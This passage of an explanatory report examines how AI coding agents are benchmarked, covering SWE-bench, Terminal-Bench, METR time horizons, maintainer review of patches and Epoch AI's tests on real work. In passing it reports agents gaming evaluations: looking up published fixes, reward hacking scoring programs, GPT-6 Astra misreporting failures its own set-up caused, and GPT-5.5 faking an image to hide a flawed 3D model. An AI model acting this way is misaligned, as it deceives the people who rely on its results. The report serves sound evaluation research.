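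Version 3.0 therefore started again with 74 harder tasks, which include producing databases, chip designs and formal proofs. The best agent solved 34%. Reviewers ran a deliberately cheating agent on each task before accepting it, and the tests run in a separate environment that the working agent cannot alter. In August the Terminal-Bench team removed eight tasks, two of them because their solutions had become public. The team also corrected 19 tasks and allowed eight hours for every task. These changes make old scores invalid, so the team named the result version 4.0.

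Agents can also find solutions during the test. In July 2026 Scale Labs had to change the tasks in *SWE Atlas*, a suite that includes writing tests for existing software, because models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the published fixes. Liu and Han had the same problem with older models. Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access but instructs them not to search for solutions, which its team found surprisingly effective.

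Other new suites keep the code secret. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses code licensed from companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, scored 38.8%. The suite has only ten tasks, so consistently solving one more would raise an agent's score by ten percentage points.

ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, avoids hidden function names. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* explains that the agent receives a manual and a finished program that it can run but not read. It then has six hours to write its own version. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database SQLite. Tests compare only behaviour, so the agent can use any internal design, but it must pass every test to solve a task.

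FrontierCode 2.0 judges code by more than tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, describes it as a private set of tasks from the AI company Cognition, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change.

### Scores in late 2026

No single suite has a published figure for every leading model. FrontierSWE v2, which tests agents on software engineering tasks, comes closest. When Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 in November 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported the model's FrontierSWE v2 score beside those of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon. Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched* reported Fable 5.2's FrontierCode result at "X-high", a setting that lets the model use more computing. Neither report names a harness. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* gave a score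 for Gemini 4 Argon, which Google announced on 30 September, on DeepSWE v1.1, another suite of long software tasks.

| Model | Suite | Score | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierSWE v2 | 69.9% | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | FrontierCode 2.0 | 49.1% | November 2026 | Mint |
| GPT-6 Astra | FrontierSWE v2 | 65.5% | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
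| Gemini 4 Carbon | FrontierSWE v2 | 61.2% | November 2026 | Hindustan Times |
| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepSWE v1.1 | 77.9% | September 2026 | Business Today |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Intelligence Index v5 | 46 points | October 2026 | Artificial Analysis |

The table lists GPT-6 Astra in place of its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes the newer model's FrontierCode 2.0 result by comparing it with that of GPT-6.2 Sol, which comes within 0.5 points at about a fifth of the cost. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, an outside test by Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first across eleven fields of work but called it bad at software engineering.

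Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model in October, although Moonshot had not yet released the weights, the files needed to run it independently. It scored 46 on an index in which coding counts for only a quarter, and the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58.

The gap between open-weight models and the best models varies greatly across test suites. When Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular toolkit for websites, ran 21 tasks three times each, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 solved 90% and the best models 92%. On Terminal-Bench 3.0, the open-weight GLM 5.2 solved 5.1% in Claude Code, while Fable 5 solved 33.8% in the same harness and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.4% in OpenAI's Codex. Easy tasks show little difference between models because nearly all models solve them. Artificial Analysis found that the open-weight gap grew from 3 points to 12 when it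 moved most of its index to private questions. Familiarity with public tests may have raised the open models' earlier scores, but the new index also contains different and harder tasks, which could also explain the wider gap.

### Why 95% does not place AI among the best programmers

On the SWE-bench family, the person who wrote the original repair scores 100% by definition, because the tests come from that person's own pull request. A model can match that score but not exceed it, even with a faster or cleaner repair. The score also doesn't measure the person's skill. The person may have been a leading expert or a student making a first contribution, and may have taken ten minutes or three weeks. They probably also discussed the change with maintainers before it was accepted.

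These suites generally lack timings of strong engineers on the same items. Even a very good engineer would fail the pylint item unless they happened to choose the name `get_annotation`. Nobody knows whether a champion would score 70% or 95% on Verified, so a model's 95% could be above or below the human level.

An internal exam at Anthropic gives a rare direct comparison with humans. Kanchwala reports the company's statement that Opus 4.5, using parallel test-time compute, outscored every human candidate within the two-hour limit. Nothing indicates, however, that the world's best engineers were among those candidates. Kanchwala also describes a trial by the technology site ZDNet in which Opus 4.5 failed half of a few small programming jobs, including a plugin for the website software WordPress.

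Passing the tests is also a lower standard than good engineering. A patch can pass while duplicating existing code or ignoring the project's conventions, and maintainers reject some patches for these reasons.

### Do the benchmarks at least rank the models?

Defenders of these suites can accept these criticisms and still argue that faulty tests affect every model equally. If so, better models still score higher, and the benchmarks remain useful for tracking progress and comparing models.

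Imperfect tests can still rank models correctly if their error rates are the same for every model. Let t be the share of faults that a model repairs, r the share of correct patches that fail the tests, and f the share of wrong patches that pass. The model's score is then t(1 − r) + (1 − t)f. If r is 10% and f is 20%, a model that repairs 90% of faults scores 83%, and one that repairs 40% scores 48%. The difference shrinks from 50 points to 35, but the order stays the same. Contamination can make r differ between models. If two models both repair 80% of faults, but one remembers the names that the tests require and only 2% of its correct patches fail, that model scores 82% and the other scores 76%.

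Of the reply's two claims, progress over time is the easier to confirm. In September 2026 Vellum reproduced OpenAI's figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, on which Fable 5 scored 42.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. On FrontierSWE v2, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. Gains this large on recent tasks are hard to attribute to memorization alone, and models have kept improving as designers replaced old test suites with new ones.

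Six models have results on both Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3.0, and 12 of the 15 possible pairs rank in the same order on both. Grok 4.5 falls from second place on version 2.1 to fourth on 3.0, and the bottom two models swap places. In all three reversed pairs, the models were within 1.1 points of each other on version 2.1. The ranking was therefore reliable for clear differences but close to arbitrary for small ones. This is an easy test of reliability, though, because the same team built both versions.

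Small leads also depend on who runs the test. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) shows Claude Mythos 5 at 84.3% in OpenAI's figures and 88.0% in Anthropic's, which used a different harness. GPT-5.6 Sol had 88.8%, so its lead was 4.5 points using OpenAI's figure for Mythos 5 and 0.8 points using Anthropic's.

Benchmarks rank models less consistently when they measure different things. In R&D World's June table, GPT-5.5 was about level with Claude Opus 4.8 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, scoring 83.4% to Opus's 82.7%, but was more than ten points behind it on SWE-bench Pro. Gemini 4 Argon did very well on DeepSWE but trailed its rivals on FrontierSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0.

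Senior SWE-Bench, a suite of feature requests and difficult bugs, shows how much the scoring rule can change results on the same tasks. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives two scores for each of four models. GPT-5.5 led on the basic score, which ignores design preferences, with 56.8%, ten points ahead of Fable 5. The "tasteful" score also takes account of design, using another part of the grading system to judge the quality of the code. Fable 5 led on that score with 29.1%, and GPT-5.5 came last with 15.9%.

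## Tasks timed against human professionals

SWE-bench and its successors generally don't include data on how long the tasks take people. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, times skilled professionals on tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then works out how long a task has to take the professionals before an agent fails half the time. This length, called the agent's 50% time horizon, has grown from about four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, whose result METR published in May 2026.

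### How METR calculates a time horizon

The tasks come from RE-Bench, another collection called HCAST, and a set of short exercises that METR wrote. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a reanalysis by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), gives looking up a fact online as an example of a four-minute task. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes a task at the long end of the range, which is to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates when they arrive from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and human experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes.

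Typically about four people attempt each task, with the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful people's times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the human time is two hours, whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. A single very slow person therefore has less influence than in an ordinary average.

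The agent then makes six independent runs at each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit by tricking the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the human time:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log2 h − log2 t)))

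Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two counts as the same step as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 4 hours. The two lengths are two doublings apart, so 0.8 = 1/(1 + exp(−2β)), which gives β = ln(4)/2, or about 0.69. The predicted success rate is 94% on a one-hour task, which is four doublings below the 50% horizon, and 20% on a 64-hour task, which is two doublings above it. With this β, the odds of success are h/t, so doubling the task's length halves them. These numbers illustrate the formula and are not measurements of any agent's performance.

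A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share the work. Its typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

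### From one hour to more than sixteen

METR published the method in March 2025 with 170 tasks. The best models then had horizons of about an hour, and a later revision of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. If that trend continued and the results carried over to real software work, AI would be able within five years to do many software tasks that take people a month.

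In January 2026, version 1.1 had 228 tasks. METR added 73, removed 15 and updated 53, in many cases because the instructions had confused people, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The table combines estimates from that version with two later ones. METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting in March 2026, so the later figures are not strictly comparable with the January ones.

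| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | METR |
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | METR |
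| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | METR |

Changing the tasks also changed the apparent speed of progress. Between the two versions, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. The doubling time for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and for models since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR had also changed the software it used to run the tests, but that made little difference. On the new tasks, o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new. METR's explanation is that the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The doubling time therefore depends on which tasks METR includes, and a one-month difference between two estimates shouldn't carry much weight.

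By February 2026 even the larger suite was becoming too easy for the models. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be 15 hours or less. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours the next month. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12 hours literally.

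The interval around that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the suite had few tasks that Opus 4.6 clearly failed. Finding the point where success falls to 50% requires tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. A curve that drops at ten hours and one that drops at fifty can therefore both fit the data. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR stressing how imprecise such an estimate is.

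METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. The interval overlaps almost completely with that of Opus 4.6, so the two estimates alone aren't enough to tell how much better Mythos Preview was. Both models were clearly ahead of those from early 2025, whose intervals end at two or three hours.

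METR responded with new measurements in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven months. The new rate is between the two that version 1.1 gave for models since 2023 and since 2024, so it looks more like a continuation of the recent pace than a new acceleration.

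The November suite has tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It also has more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker on those that require judgement. Longer tasks help with the shortage of failures, since even a very strong agent will fail some of them. But the times people would need for them are also estimates, and checking an estimate of several weeks is expensive because it means paying several people to do the job.

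### Whose hours these are

To establish how long each task takes, METR hires human baseliners, who are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Those who attempted the software tasks had more experience than the others. Their times are therefore a good standard of ordinary professional skill. METR did not set out to recruit contest champions or the senior maintainers of large projects, and no one has published times for such people on these tasks.

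The baseliners also came to each task with little or no knowledge of the code, and the instructions had to contain everything they needed. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who has worked on a project for years would often be much quicker, because they already know where the relevant files are and what went wrong last time.

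In the November 2026 critique *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reports estimates that an expert in a task's particular field could be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. At that ratio, a task at the edge of a 16-hour horizon would take the expert about an hour and a half. If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, a tenfold gap would represent about a year of progress. This assumes that experts have the same advantage on short and long tasks. Their advantage could easily grow with length, because familiarity with a system also helps them avoid designs that cause trouble later.

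The best programmers are faster than others, and they can also solve problems that others can't solve at all. METR's human times come from successful attempts, so METR would have to estimate the time for any problem that no baseliner solved. A long horizon shows that an agent can do work that would take a competent professional a long time, but not that it can do what only a few people in the world can do, which is closer to what the AtCoder finals tested.

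Many of the human times are experts' estimates rather than measurements. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the 228 tasks, because it either couldn't obtain valid timings or had too few successes. The share is much higher among the long tasks that matter most for current models. In version 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. An estimate of 12 or 16 hours therefore rests mainly on how long experts thought the tasks would take.

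ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much these weaknesses matter. METR computes its intervals as if every human time were known exactly. Including the uncertainty in those times widens the intervals by only 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that several people failed is harder than the successful times suggest. If all the times were off by as much as individual people differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 16-hour horizon could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

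Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. They are stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor also multiplies every horizon by that factor, which leaves the growth rate unchanged. ErnestScribbler identifies one possible exception, which only METR has the data to test. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short relative to the rest. The newest models' horizons would then be too low, and true progress would be faster than the published trend.

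### How tidy the tasks are

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace human workers. One of his objections is that the people timed were a small and biased sample of METR's peers. The sample is small, with about four attempts per task. But ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that this mostly affects the number of hours, and that only a systematic difference between short and long tasks would overturn the trend.

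Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and the evidence for this comes from METR's own paper. A program has to be able to score every task, which rules out work whose quality is a matter of opinion. No task involves cooperating or competing with anyone else. Few require careful use of a limited resource or make mistakes hard to recover from. An agent can usually try again after failing, whereas a programmer who deletes a company's customer records may not get another chance.

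METR accepts most of this. It calls its tasks much cleaner than economically valuable work and says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs. In the original study, agents did worse on the messier tasks. In later work, agents scored substantially lower when METR judged their whole output instead of relying on automatic scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also gives a much lower figure for the company's own research work, where agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October 2026.

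METR defends the measure by pointing to other fields, where it found similar exponential growth in horizons but at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. This supports using the measure to follow progress and to compare models whose horizons are far apart, but it also means that nobody can apply a horizon from METR's suite to a software company's daily work. Witkin is therefore right about the popular reading of the graph, but goes too far in suggesting that the graph has almost no substance.

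### The 50% bar

After METR published its result for Mythos Preview, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main problem with this kind of AI, and that a graph based on a 50% success rate does not address it. Few employers would keep a programmer who failed half of the assigned work. Some commentators had said that the model "broke" the graph by solving nearly everything in the suite. Marcus replied that there was still plenty of room for improvement at an 80% success rate, and more at 95%.

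Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours, a quarter of its 16-hour 50% horizon. With the values from the worked example, the formula gives a 95% horizon of about 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of about 10 minutes. The 16-hour figure would be of little use to someone who needs a program to be right 99 times in 100 and has no way to check it.

METR gives practical reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and time. Faulty tasks would also matter much more. If the scoring program wrongly rejected good answers to 2% of the tasks, for example, even a perfect agent could not reach 99%. METR also says the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. Marcus's point about the level still holds, because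 horizons that double at the same pace stay the same factor apart.

The 50% figure also combines tasks a model always fails with tasks it fails only sometimes. METR examined GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included its horizon under the first version of the suite. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help mainly with the mixed third. This pattern is better for users than a 50% chance of success on every task, because they can learn from experience which tasks to give the model.

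Comparing agents with people at the 50% level would also require the human success rate, which the horizon does not include. METR's contractors failed some tasks too. An agent that completes half of the 16-hour tasks is less reliable than a person who completes them all, but it may not be less reliable than the contractors were.

The choice of curve matters much less for these short tasks than for very long ones. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers an alternative to METR's formula, in which the chance of success halves with each further stretch of length h: p = 2^(−t/h). An agent with a 16-hour horizon would then have an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, close to the 4 hours in the worked example. On a 64-hour task, however, its chance of success would be 6% instead of 20%. Predictions for work much longer than the tasks in the suite therefore depend heavily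 on which curve is assumed.

### Whether longer means harder

The method measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, which Marcus regards as its basic flaw. A long task may be tedious rather than hard, and an AI's strengths differ from a person's. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* acknowledges that AI fails at some spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments, and that it can quickly do some work that would take people an extremely long time. It still considers the strikingly clear trend a sign that METR is measuring something real.

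Nguyen and Fithian tested the connection between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI, using 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data with a flexible curve that only had to keep rising. They fitted the curve to four-fifths of the data at a time and predicted the remaining fifth, and it did better than METR's approach.

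The time a task took humans was a good guide overall to its difficulty for AI, and the relationship was close to METR's assumption except between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, difficulty barely rose with human time, so a model needs much less improvement to extend its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

GPT-4 was in the flat region, and the best models left it around the end of 2024. Part of the rapid growth measured since 2023 may therefore have required less improvement than the number of doublings suggests. The later rise from one hour to five or more is better evidence of a large gain in ability. The 10-minute horizon at 99% in the example above is also unreliable, because it falls where METR's formula fits worst. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. The formula doesn't create that pattern,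 because release dates aren't used to estimate each horizon.

### Comparing by cost

A time horizon doesn't measure what the agent's work costs, and it requires tasks with a pass-or-fail result. METR has also compared people and an AI model by cost, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. It estimated that human work on the speedrun costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. It then looked for the budget at which people and the AI model would achieve the same gain, which it calls the model's expenditure horizon. The AI model achieves more than people for the same money only below that budget.

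The models were ahead of people only below a budget threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,300 depending on the model. A threshold of $0 means that people were better value at every budget. Spent on people, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%, so even the model with the highest threshold was ahead only for very small improvements.

This result is compatible with a horizon of 16 hours, though it sounds far less impressive. At $100 an hour, for example, $3,300 pays for 33 hours of a specialist's work. The speedrun is also a harder standard than METR's timed tasks, because its competitors know the problem very well and have already made the easy gains by building on one another's records.

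A separate test, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, compares models with the human record on a version of the speedrun that concerns the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training. Across 153 runs, none of the 18 models matched the record. Claude Fable 5 came closest, closing 81.7% of the gap in 8.7 days of agent time, and Claude Opus 5 was second with 53.6%. Fable 5 had closed only about 40% after its first 24 hours, so about half of its progress came from another week of work.

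## AI work graded by experienced engineers and researchers

Software graded nearly all the benchmark and timed-task results described so far. AI has done less well when researchers have asked experienced people to grade its work. In the most careful of these studies, maintainers of three Python projects would have rejected about half of the AI patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests.

### What a reviewer notices

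Tests check whether a program behaves as their writers expected, but a maintainer also reads the change. In the Django fault described earlier, the rule for valid usernames accepted a name ending in a line break. If a model left the rule alone and added a separate check for line breaks everywhere Django accepts a username, the tests would pass. A maintainer would probably still reject the patch, because anyone who later changed the rule would have to find and update every copy of the check. If the model had also reformatted the rest of the file, the maintainer would have to read hundreds of altered lines to find the few that mattered. Projects also have their own conventions for names, error messages and documentation, and code that ignores them is harder for others to work on.

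A reviewer can also ask whether the patch solves the right problem. Users report symptoms, and a patch can remove the symptom in the reported case without fixing its cause. Tests that cover only the reported case won't reveal this.

Human reviewers are sometimes right to accept code that the tests reject. OpenAI notes that programmers wrote the issues and pull requests behind these benchmarks for one another, often over long exchanges, and that the tests check one specific change. In the pylint case, a maintainer could have accepted any sensible function name or asked for a different one.

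### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two work on scikit-learn (a machine-learning library), one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a testing tool). Together they covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The patches came from existing runs of five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

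METR put each patch into a private copy of the project from when the fault existed. The maintainers reviewed each patch on GitHub as they would any other pull request, without knowing which ones came from AI. They accepted it or asked for changes, and gave their main reason for any rejection. They reviewed 296 AI patches, about nine in ten of which had passed the tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted at the time. This time they accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers are evidently inconsistent, so METR divided every model's acceptance rate by this 68% baseline. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would get an adjusted score of 50%.

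After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below their test scores (standard error 2.7 points). Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR's counts imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

The "roughly half" in METR's summary is less certain than the gap itself. With only 47 human patches, the 95% margin of error puts the true baseline between 55% and 81%, and METR's intervals don't account for this uncertainty. The adjusted share of passing AI patches that maintainers would reject is about 30% if the baseline is 55%, and just over 50% if it is 81%.

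Maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the reported problem. The last is the most serious, because those patches had passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't work properly. On many issues where earlier models had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4 failed only on code quality, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as those two models, but its code quality was substantially worse.

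Poor style is usually easier to correct than a wrong fix. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while the human contributors had usually revised their work in response to comments before a project accepted it. The maintainers may also have recognised some of those old patches. Both things favoured the humans. METR also made some allowances for the models, by deleting leftover debugging files and telling the maintainers to ignore the absence of tests, which projects normally require. The study is therefore good evidence that passing the tests is not enough to pass review, but much weaker evidence of how far the models were behind the people who wrote the original patches.

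METR counted every patch that failed the tests as one that a maintainer would reject. To check this, maintainers reviewed 31 failing patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid repair. OpenAI's audit of Verified found many faulty items, but it looked at items that a model kept failing. Its engineers also asked whether the tests could reject a good repair, whereas METR's maintainers asked whether the tests had actually rejected one. METR's 31 patches were not a random sample, but correcting for the error rate they suggest barely changed its result.

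The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's standards or that maintainer's own. The tasks were also small. The average human patch changed about 17 lines, so reviewers had little chance to judge how well a model designs anything large.

As of December 2026, the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than 14 months old, and the oldest dates from mid-2024. The best score on SWE-bench Verified has since passed 95%. The gap between test scores and acceptance by maintainers may have widened too, but METR's trend is too uncertain to project onto today's models. METR found that acceptance had risen 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores. That difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when only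 models that led the field at release are counted, and it reverses for scikit-learn.

FrontierCode 2.0, which also uses a maintainer's approval as its standard, provides more recent but indirect evidence. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, far below the top scores on Verified. But the tasks are different, so the gap doesn't measure how many passing patches a maintainer would now reject.

### Epoch AI's test of its own jobs

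Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has graded newer models on a wider range of work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. On every task, all six fell short of the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model received its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch had run the same tasks with earlier models in October.

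In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's researchers graded the AI's results by hand against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's work. The score is the percentage of requirements met, and at 100% Epoch would be content to hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work they produced.

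A model can have a fairly high average score and still fail every task. If a task had ten requirements, and a model had an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it would meet all ten only 14% of the time. With a 65% chance, it would do so about 1% of the time. Real requirements are neither independent nor equally hard. Hong and colleagues suspect that the models earned many of their points on easier requirements, such as suggesting a promising research direction, and lost them on harder ones, such as turning it into an experiment that someone could run.

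In the November study, GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 reached 82%. The gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

Part of the explanation may be that a combined index can hide opposite strengths. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee broke down the index for the two models' predecessors, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which scored 166 and 164 overall. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by 164 to 167. Those two predecessors later tied in Epoch's October test, however, so this can't be the full explanation.

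Another possibility is that GPT-6.2 Astra is worse at working out what people want from it. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to understand what the user asked for, and reports mostly negative feedback from users. This judgement is informal, but it fits with the model keeping up on benchmarks, where the task is spelled out, and falling behind on office work, where it often isn't.

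### Coding tasks and research tasks

Only part of Epoch's average concerns programming, so the 17 points don't measure the difference between two programmers. Of the five areas, building interactive data tools is the closest to ordinary software work. Mantell and Stewart report that the top models from the October round did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Open-weight models had trouble even with those. In the November study, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would, but not as well as an employee would.

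Epoch had also removed one task, making basic charts, from the set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its own work. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore does not cover a task that AI could usually do.

The models did worse on the research tasks. In November they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the findings that mattered. This can happen even when the code runs. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. An experienced researcher would be suspicious of so many empty results, but a test that only checked whether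 the experiment ran and produced a table would have passed it.

A much larger study of AI research found similar results. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that each typically led a study over 12 weeks, mostly on language models. In a blind comparison with recent human papers, the agents' work scored higher for rigour, clarity and careful claims, but lower for novelty and significance. A genuinely new method, concept or type of problem appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents'. Language models supplied at least some of those ratings, which is a reason for caution.

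### Why AI graders cannot yet replace people

Grading by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers use another model as the judge. In Hong's study, the models preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is one reason to distrust this method. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues examined 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less biased towards their own work, and could be more biased.

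The Remote Labor Index is a test built on paid freelance projects. People at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, compare each AI result with one that a paid professional produced. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the team tried replacing these people with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in the right order, but its score was almost three times too high for GPT-5.5 and about two and a half times too high for Claude Opus 4.8.

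The Center explains that a fair judge has to open the files in the right professional software and use it competently, which is what current agents do worst. On an architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building whose 3D model was still flawed. A judge could discover this only by opening the model and inspecting its geometry. Similarly, when the agents in the 936-study project set up their own journal, running the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

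An AI judge that overrates every model can still be useful for ranking them, but not if it overrates some more than others. That could happen with GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi considers very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

### METR's judgement tasks

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that depend on judgement and matter for AI research. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

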